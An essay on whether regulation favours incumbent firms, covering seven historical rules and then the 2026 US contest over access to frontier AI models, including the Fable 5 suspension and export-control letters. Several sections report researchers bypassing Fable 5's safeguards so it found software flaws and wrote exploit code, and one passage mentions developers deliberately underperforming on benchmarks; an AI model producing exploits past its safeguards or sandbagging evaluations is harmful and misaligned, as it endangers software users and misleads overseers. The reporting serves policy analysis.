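Economic theory predicts that established firms will seek, and profit from, limits on entry, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Seven American and European rules for earlier technologies provide some evidence. The relevant facts about each rule are what the public feared, who asked for the rule, what it required, what happened to entry and prices afterwards, and what else could explain the result. Incumbents gained under five of the rules, or economists have argued that they did. The other two opened markets that incumbents had kept largely to themselves.

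### Radio licences

Commercial radio began in the United States in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. The 1912 licensing law, which Congress had written with radio telegraphy in mind, gave the secretary of commerce, Herbert Hoover, no grounds for refusing anyone a licence. Hoover stopped issuing licences anyway once the channels were full, so newcomers had to buy an existing station. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, reports that the Chicago Tribune bought one for $50,000 in 1924. Two years later the Chicago Federation of Labor faced a price of $250,000.

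In 1926 a federal court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover couldn't set conditions such as a station's wavelength or hours. Stations then broadcast wherever and whenever they liked, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes the result as chaos. Congress created the Federal Radio Commission (1927) to restore order. The commission had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, and it found 129 of them operating between the authorised frequencies, where each one disturbed three channels.

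Under the Radio Act of 1927, nobody could own a frequency, but the Federal Radio Commission could license a station for up to three years if this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". This standard was so broad that the commission could turn away a newcomer whose equipment worked perfectly.

Large broadcasters had asked for a standard like this before the interference began. At an industry conference in November 1925, their new trade association proposed that licences should depend on public convenience and necessity, with "due consideration" for existing stations. The conference also voted down a plan to widen the broadcasting band by about half. Hazlett concludes that the Act was a bargain in which broadcasters got free, protected frequencies and politicians got influence over a powerful medium.

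He rejects the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that legislators had failed to see that property rights could prevent interference. In the autumn of 1926, an Illinois court had shown them how. It ruled that the Tribune's station, WGN, had built up a right through use, and protected it from a rival that had moved close to its frequency. Within weeks, both houses of Congress passed a resolution denying that anyone could acquire such rights.

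Entry became much harder. The commission refused to widen the band, and one commissioner said it could see "no present hope" for several hundred applicants. By Hazlett's count, the commission declined to renew 83 licences in July 1927. It also let some large stations, most of them affiliated with networks, raise their power from 5,000 watts to as much as 50,000. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. By the end of 1938, stations affiliated with NBC and CBS had more than 85% of the country's night-time broadcasting power, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

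Listeners paid nothing for programmes, so there is no consumer price to compare. Station prices show that frequencies were valuable even before the Act, so it protected an advantage that early broadcasters already had. When AT&T sold a New York station to RCA in September 1926, $800,000 of the $1 million price was for the channel.

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, think legislators were more sincere than Hazlett allows. Many of them feared that a few owners would control what they expected to become the most powerful political medium in the country. Representative Luther Johnson argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, others could start new ones, but nobody could start a new station once the frequencies had run out. The Act prohibited unlawful monopolies in radio and barred foreigners from holding licences. The ban on foreigners reduced the number of potential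 buyers, so it is hard to explain as a favour to station owners.

The decision not to widen the band is also weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. Moss and Decker (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, found that every major interest group publicly opposed widening it in 1927, while broadcasters were divided. The industry argued that listeners would have to buy new sets. Hazlett replies that old sets would still have received the existing stations, and he notes that a listeners' association in Indiana had asked for a study of a wider band. The views of people who hoped to start a station were probably also less visible than those of existing owners.

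Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934, after seeing how it worked. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act* (Hazlett, 2014) treats the re-enactment as important evidence of what legislators had wanted. But that decision may show only that they were content with the results, or that broadcasters had become harder to challenge. Whatever their motives, legislators who feared concentrated control had created a system that two networks dominated within about a decade. The networks might have grown large anyway, because a programme costs much the same to make whether it airs on one station or a hundred.

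### Trucking permits

During the Depression, many Americans with a truck carried freight for whatever they could get. Officials feared that this competition would bankrupt carriers and put exhausted drivers on the roads. The railways, which were losing business to trucks, wanted trucking regulated too. So did the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railways, and eventually the truckers' own trade association.

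The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 required most new interstate carriers that served the public to get a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". Carriers already in business by the middle of that year could claim the right to continue on their existing routes. They could also oppose a newcomer's application by arguing that they already served the area well enough. Carriers had to publish their rates in advance, which gave competitors time to object to a price cut. From 1948, carriers could set rates together without breaking antitrust law.

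The best evidence on prices comes from trucking rates for poultry. The Act exempted trucks carrying unprocessed farm products from the permit and rate rules, and in the 1950s courts decided that fresh and frozen poultry qualified. The US Department of Agriculture found that rates fell by about a third after these rulings. Poultry trucks still had to follow the Act's safety rules, such as limits on drivers' hours, so lifting those rules can't explain the fall in rates, although some hauliers may have obeyed them less carefully.

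Permits also became valuable property that carriers bought and sold. When Congress made entry much easier in 1980, American accounting rules required carriers to write off what they had paid for them. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled within a decade. Drivers had also gained from regulation. In 1987 the economist Nancy Rose estimated that unionised drivers' pay advantage over other drivers fell from about 50% to less than 30% after the reform. Some of the savings for customers therefore came from lower wages for drivers rather than greater efficiency.

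Fear of ruinous competition was reasonable in 1935, when much of the economy had collapsed, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the rules lasted 45 years, through several decades of growth.

### Limits on cable television

Cable television began as a way to bring broadcasts to towns with poor reception. By the 1960s, cable companies were also bringing distant stations to places that already had their own. Broadcasters warned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that local stations would lose viewers and close, leaving households that couldn't afford cable without free local news.

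In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the 100 largest television markets from importing distant stations unless they showed at a hearing that doing so would serve the public interest. It later restricted the films and sports that cable companies could sell on separate pay channels. Hazlett cites the treatment of cable as a leading example of the FCC's efforts to keep the competition broadcasters faced far below what was technically possible.

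A federal court struck down the pay-channel restrictions in 1977, and the FCC dropped its main limits on cable systems carrying distant stations in 1980. About a fifth of American homes with television had cable that year, and more than half had it by 1990. The number of commercial television stations also grew during the 1980s, so the warning that cable would force local stations to close seems to have been exaggerated.

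Deregulation doesn't fully explain cable's growth. In 1975 the pay channel HBO began sending its programmes to cable systems by satellite, and other national channels soon followed. Cable companies would therefore have had more to sell in the 1980s even under the old rules. But without those rules, they might have grown faster in the big cities before satellites arrived.

Broadcasters also complained, fairly, that they paid for programmes that cable companies could retransmit for free. In 1976 Congress let cable companies carry the programmes in return for a set fee to the copyright owners. The fee addressed the unfairness without excluding anyone, which suggests that the earlier restrictions had been broader than that problem required.

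### The 1962 drug amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating American drug companies in 1959 because he thought their prices were too high. His bill became a safety law after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The companies had not asked for the bill and resisted much of it, and Congress removed Kefauver's proposals to weaken their patents.

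Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could sell the drug if the agency didn't object in time. The 1962 amendments also required evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The company now had to wait for the FDA's approval, which in effect replaced a duty to test and report with a licence.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effects of the 1962 amendments. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the amendments, compared with about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using data from the pre-1962 drug market, he predicted that the number would have stayed close to the old level without the change. After allowing for the amendments' benefits, he estimated consumers' net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

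In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas compared American drug companies with British ones, which had not faced the same rules. He found that research at smaller American companies became far less productive. Research at the largest companies suffered moderately, but they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost. Drug companies had fought the bill, yet the largest ended up better off, so a firm's opposition to a rule is poor evidence that the rule will hurt it.

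Critics disputed Peltzman's estimates, partly because the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects causes common to both countries, such as the growing difficulty of finding new drugs, American regulation would account for roughly a halving, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold drop.

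Peltzman also found little sign that the amendments had kept useless drugs off the market, but he judged usefulness partly by whether doctors and patients kept buying a drug, and doctors can keep prescribing one that doesn't work. By 1984, the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and classed 1,051 of them as not effective. Patients had been paying for these drugs and may have missed better treatment because of them.

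The amendments' effect on safety is harder to judge. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, because an examiner, Frances Kelsey, wasn't satisfied with the evidence. But the manufacturer had given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in loosely supervised trials, and the amendments put such trials under much closer control. Anyone weighing the amendments' benefits against their drawbacks has to decide how much preventing another thalidomide is worth, without knowing how many such disasters the amendments prevented.

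### Europe's data-protection regulation

The European Commission proposed GDPR in 2012 in response to fears about what companies did with people's personal information. Privacy campaigners supported it, while large American technology companies lobbied to weaken it. When it took effect in May 2018, it did not require a permit to launch an app or a website, but app developers had to get people's permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. They also had to let people see, correct and erase their data, as the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* explains.

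The study *Privacy and Market Concentration* follows more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors they use to show advertisements, load content and measure audiences. It reports that websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the regulation took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

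Economists usually measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares, so it can rise even when every firm loses customers. Suppose one vendor serves 60 websites and another serves 40. If they drop to 57 and 28, the total falls by 15%, but the larger vendor's share rises from 60% to 67% and the measure rises by about 7%. The actual increase in concentration was mostly among vendors that use personal data, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of it.

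This could have happened for two reasons. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, point out that larger vendors have more resources for compliance, but also that websites may prefer them because their products are better. A website that drops a few vendors will keep the most useful ones. Exempting small vendors from paperwork would help if compliance costs were the problem, but it would do little for a vendor that websites considered dispensable.

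The overall effect did not last. In a 2022 version of the study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg report that vendor use and concentration had returned to normal by the end of 2018, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most. Websites may have found compliance easier than feared, or stopped worrying when regulators imposed few penalties.

Losses were larger among apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps and a halving of new launches to the GDPR. They then modeled which apps people use and when launching one is profitable, to compare the long-run market with and without the regulation. In the model, the regulation lowered both total app use and consumer surplus, the value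 people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

These figures are probably less certain than they look. Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store during this period, and the effects of those removals are hard to separate from the effects of the law. The law applied to any app with users in Europe, wherever its developer was based, so few comparable apps were unaffected. The results also show that the market shrank, which doesn't mean that large developers gained.

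The estimated loss leaves out any gains in privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, according to the NBER's summary. Nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so a cost that discourages thousands of launches probably also prevents a few that many people would have valued, even if the law was meant to discourage some of the missing apps.

### Attaching devices to the telephone network

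For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and prohibited customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. It argued that faulty devices could damage the network. The rule also protected the company's equipment business.

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The device let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user placed a telephone handset in a cradle, so the Carterfone had no electrical connection to the network. AT&T told customers they weren't allowed to use it. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the question to the FCC.

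In 1968 the FCC decided that the Carterfone did no harm and that AT&T's prohibition was unlawful, but telephone companies could still set standards to protect the network. AT&T responded by requiring many customers who connected other companies' equipment to rent a protective device from the telephone company. Competitors could now sell their products, but the rental made those products more expensive to use.

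AT&T's warnings had some basis. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but it thought enforced technical standards could prevent this. In 1975 the FCC adopted such standards, which limited, for example, the voltage and signal strength a device could send down the line. Manufacturers could register a product by showing that it met the standards, and customers could then plug it in without renting anything from AT&T. After a court upheld the programme in 1977, registration gradually replaced the protective devices.

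Customers could then choose among many makers of telephones, answering machines, fax machines and modems. Cheaper electronics would have made some of these products possible anyway, and the break-up of AT&T in 1984 further weakened its hold on the market. It is hard to say how much the FCC's decisions alone reduced prices. But they ended AT&T's power to decide whether a competitor's product could reach customers, and connecting other companies' equipment did not cause the widespread damage AT&T had predicted.

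### Cheaper approval for generic drugs

The 1962 drug amendments left many drugs without a cheaper competitor for years after their patents expired, an effect that few people seem to have intended. A company that wanted to copy a newer drug usually had to provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, even though the original manufacturer had already done so. Patients and insurers complained about prices, while the original manufacturers complained that long testing used up much of the life of their patents.

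Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic manufacturer had to show that its copy contained the same active ingredient and that the body absorbed it in much the same way. It could do this with a small study and rely on the original drug's evidence for the rest. In exchange, the makers of new drugs could get up to five extra years of patent protection.

The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1998 that generics' share of prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996. In 1983 only about a third of the best-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic version, but by the late 1990s nearly all did. The office estimated that generics saved buyers at pharmacies $8 billion to $10 billion in 1994.

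States had also contributed by repealing laws that stopped pharmacists from substituting a generic for a brand-name drug, and insurers contributed by encouraging patients to accept the cheaper version. Incumbents also found new ways to delay competition, such as paying a generic manufacturer to postpone its launch. Still, the law made entry much cheaper because generic manufacturers no longer had to repeat expensive trials, and it protected patients by still requiring a test for each copy.

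### The pattern and its limits

These rules differed in what they required of a newcomer and in how much influence they gave the firms already in the market.

| Rule | What a newcomer needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio Act, 1927** | A licence that officials could refuse on broad public-interest grounds | Several hundred applicants had no prospect of a station |
| **Motor Carrier Act, 1935** | A certificate that existing carriers could oppose | Poultry rates fell by about a third once the rule no longer applied |
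| **Cable limits, 1966** | A successful hearing before importing distant stations into large markets | Cable spread quickly after the limits ended, with help from satellites |
| **Drug amendments, 1962** | Evidence that the drug worked, and the FDA's approval | Fewer new drugs, with small companies hit hardest |
| **GDPR, 2018** | Compliance with data-protection duties, but no permit | Fewer apps, and a mostly temporary rise in vendor concentration |
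| **Telephone registration, 1975** | A device that met published technical limits | Many new equipment makers |
| **Generic drug law, 1984** | Evidence that the copy matched the original | Generics' share of prescriptions more than doubled by 1996 |

Incumbents got the most direct protection in radio, trucking and cable, where a newcomer had to convince officials that the public needed another competitor. A trucking company with safe trucks and careful drivers could still be denied a certificate if existing carriers showed that they already served the route. The rules for telephone equipment and generic drugs covered only the product, so AT&T could not keep out a compliant telephone by arguing that the market already had enough.

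The 1962 drug amendments and GDPR show that expensive evidence and compliance duties alone can severely hurt small firms, even if nobody asks whether the market needs those firms. A safety test for AI models could resemble telephone registration, drug approval or even a radio licence, depending on how much it costs and how freely officials can refuse a model that passes.

Seven cases can't show how often regulation favours incumbents. Most are famous because economists used them to argue about this question, and all but one are American. Rules that worked well without favouring anyone attract less attention. The two rules that opened markets were also meant to increase competition, so they show that product standards are compatible with competition, but not that every safety standard leaves a market open.

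Inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits is also risky. Decker, Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Capturing History*, trace this habit to George Stigler, who suggested deducing a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. They object that a historical case interpreted this way can't serve as evidence for Stigler's theory, because the interpretation already assumes the theory. The history of the 1962 amendments supports their warning, since the largest drug companies benefited from a law they had resisted.

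Comparisons within a single industry are more convincing than the number of cases on each side. Poultry hauliers' rates fell after they were exempted from the permit system, while the safety rules they faced stayed the same. The telephone network needed protection from bad equipment throughout, and the FCC found a way to provide it without making customers get AT&T's permission or rent its protective devices. In both industries, incumbents had benefited from restrictions that were not needed for safety.

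That conclusion is harder to apply when the product itself is dangerous. Trucking certificates mostly protected other truckers, whereas the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide protected children, whether or not it also helped competing drug companies. Judging whether a safety rule was worth having requires an estimate of the harm it prevented, not just its effects on entry and prices.

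## The contest over access to AI in the United States in 2026

In 2026 no US law required a licence to release an AI model, but officials limited who could use several of the most capable models by writing to their developers or asking them to wait. Herbert Hoover did something similar in the 1920s, when he stopped issuing radio licences before Congress had given anyone the power to refuse them.

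### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April, Anthropic itself imposed the year's first important restriction by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software before such models became widely available. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware. The partners got a tool that their competitors and most independent researchers couldn't buy.

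On its first day in office, the Trump administration revoked a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests, but by the spring of 2026 it was considering reviews of its own. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI". An early draft of an executive order would have made reviews mandatory. By May the draft ruled out licensing but still gave the government 90 days of access to a model. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

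In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers of these models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

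In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public might wait longer, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves.

Trump also declared that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

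The scheme spared developers a licensing requirement and gave officials a way to see models early. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were promised help in getting defensive tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme would miss dangerous models if their developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The criteria were already fairly narrow, since a benchmark of hacking ability could overlook a model whose main danger was biological.

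### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised this, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

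At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

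Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

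Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of exploit code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the government hasn't published the evaluation it relied on. Officials may have cared less about these flaws than about how quickly somebody had got past the safeguards.

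Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A member of Congress asked him about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, which Kessler neither confirmed nor denied. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported.

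### Treating access as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

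Treating use of a hosted model as an export was new. A customer in Canada who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model file. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had no such power.

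An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the department could have relied on the model's answers instead, since those do reach the user. It notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no particular outputs. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

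Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June for his evidence and legal authority. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 law. Kessler answered in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

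One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, so there was little left for a court to block.

### How access came back

The models returned in stages, and the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 June** | General release | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet announced |
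| **12 June** | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet announced |
| **26 June** | Nobody | Approval for roughly 100 US companies and federal agencies | About 20 organisations |
| **1 July** | Users worldwide | US organisations, with talks continuing about partners abroad | Limited preview, before a wider release that month |

The order in which the models returned makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had them. A hundred known organisations are easier to watch than the general public, even if their version refuses fewer requests. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

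Four days later he removed the licence requirement for both models. S&P Global's report calls the outcome a partial reversal, which fits the 26 June letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's later statement that the controls "are withdrawn".

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and passes them to an older model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, supply staff and computing power for government testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

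Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave people abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little skill to use or was easy to find. If an agreed scale had existed in June, it might have shown whether the government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

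### The first customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos 5. It had shown the government the model beforehand. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

That wording could describe mere notification. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance first, while OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. The difference may have been small in practice, because a company that wants officials' goodwill would find it hard to ignore their feedback about a customer. OpenAI didn't name the organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20.

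Sol had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI still cited its uncertainty about such tests as a reason for a phased release, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to the government.

OpenAI said it had agreed to the arrangement because doing so seemed the surest way to a general release within weeks. It still objected to making it permanent, because the arrangement kept the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad.

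### How a voluntary system could stop a release

Trump's order didn't require developers to get a licence, but it left in place the export laws under which the Commerce Department could demand one. An official who thought a developer had released a model too early could send a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately. Other departments didn't have to agree, and nobody had to publish the reasons. If the developer couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, it would have to withdraw the model completely.

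When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer could still decline the review, but it had seen that the bureau might then restrict its model.

A company that completed a review could still receive such a letter. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it received the letter anyway. The June order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Anthropic lost 19 days of general sales, less than the 30 days a full review might take. But a company can plan around a scheduled review, whereas a sudden suspension cuts off customers who have already built the model into their work.

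Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A formal licensing law could at least give applicants published criteria and a right of appeal, so people who oppose licensing because they distrust officials have reason to dislike the informal system even more.

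The strongest defence of the informal system is that it is fast. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of being approved. That was an exaggeration, but Congress would have struggled to write a law in the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The need for speed doesn't explain, however, why officials couldn't publish their reasons afterwards.

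Users abroad had the weakest position. They lost both models on 12 June, as Americans did, but the first approvals went to US organisations. Foreigners could use Mythos 5 if they worked for an approved organisation, but foreign hospitals and power companies could not. Axios reported that the loss had set back allies' cyber capabilities. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that such episodes will encourage other countries to build their own frontier models or buy from less restrictive suppliers. For many, the quickest alternative would be a Chinese open-weight model, which American officials also regard as a danger.

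### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Its test results and low price unsettled investors in American AI companies, and some officials wanted to act against it. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and had illegally acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days in June and then from 1 July, so Moonshot would have had little time to distill it, though distillation late in training can be quick.

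These accusations support different remedies. The remedy for chip smuggling is better enforcement of export controls, while unlawful distillation might justify a lawsuit or sanctions against the company responsible. A ban on Chinese models would also affect American users who had broken no rule. Four days before the July letter on open weights, news appeared that the administration was reviving the idea of such a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

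The letter's first 25 signatories included chip makers, software companies, investors and open-source groups. The letter did not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which made it easier to sign for companies that wanted American open models protected but did not want to defend Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it by comparing open models to open-source software, which many people doubted in the 1980s and which later became part of the foundations of the internet (Fortune, 2026). The history of open-source software is good evidence that open development can produce reliable and widely used technology. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because a web server can't help an untrained person carry out a cyberattack.

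The signatories also answered the safety argument by pointing out that people can breach or misuse closed models too. Fable 5's safeguards had just been bypassed. But because Anthropic hosted the model, it was able to withdraw it within hours and return it with a new safeguard.

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* argued that the three big companies that had not signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recorded 235 signatories by 2 August. Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass in Fable 5, was among them. The companies that signed wanted to avoid broad restrictions, but signing did not commit any of them to publishing a model.

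### Amodei's position and the lobbying

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. He also suggested that Chinese-made models violate US rules. Critics interpreted this as a request to ban his competitors, but Anthropic denied that he was asking for a ban.

The two positions are compatible as long as the test doesn't assume the model is a hosted product. A model would then stay available only if it passed, whether it was a Chinese open-weight model or a closed American one.

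American AI companies had warned officials about distillation for most of 2026, according to Bloomberg. The companies were lobbying against a practice that costs them money, and their warnings gave officials a reason to act against Chinese developers. The warnings don't show that the companies asked for a ban on open weights, and outsiders can't check whether they privately asked officials for more than they have said publicly.

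### The August framework and its exemption

The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August, around the deadline in Trump's order, but did not publish it. The benchmark and the threshold for a covered model were classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also wouldn't disclose the contents of the framework itself, which was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Start-ups had no such chance to influence the rules or find out whether the rules would apply to them.

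One reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret is that developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on published questions. Another is that the questions might reveal useful methods of attack. Neither reason applies to procedural details, such as how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners.

At a meeting on 4 August, officials told the companies that open-weight models would be exempt. Two accounts of this decision appeared, both relying on anonymous sources. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, emphasised Chinese models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for open models in general and a focus on American developers' leading products. Neither limits the exemption to American models.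 A general exemption would fit both accounts, but nobody outside the process can be sure without the text.

The exemption probably changed little for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer their models for NSA testing. It mattered more to American companies, which might be asked for early access to a hosted model but not to an equally capable model whose weights they planned to publish.

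The argument from irreversibility would suggest the opposite. The administration's choice is easier to defend if open models stay several months behind, because the government would already have seen any dangerous capability in a hosted model. If the gap closes, or if an open developer reaches a dangerous capability first, the review will miss the release that is hardest to undo.

Bloomberg called the exemption a setback for Amodei. Supporters of the July letter got most of what they wanted, though the record doesn't show that the letter caused the decision. The administration also had an upcoming summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and had favoured open models since 2025. Cairncross repeated that support on the day of the meeting.

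Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a more permanent arrangement in which an independent agency would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. This would address the companies' complaint about unpredictable decisions and bring in people who understand the models. It would also give established companies influence over the reviews that newcomers have to pass, which is the risk described in Stigler's theory.

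### Bills and campaign money

Members of Congress proposed several alternatives to the administration's system. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain AI systems to be evaluated before deployment. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports. The licensing bill from Sanders and Casar would go furthest.

Anthropic's draft bill addresses the power to stop a release most directly. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that Fable 5 posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Under the letter Lutnick actually sent, the department didn't have to prove anything to anyone outside the executive branch first. Anthropic says the evidence consisted of a few minor flaws that older models could also find. If that is right, the department would probably have lost in court. Critics could argue that the bill's standard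 is too demanding, since officials may have to act before they can prove how bad an attack would be.

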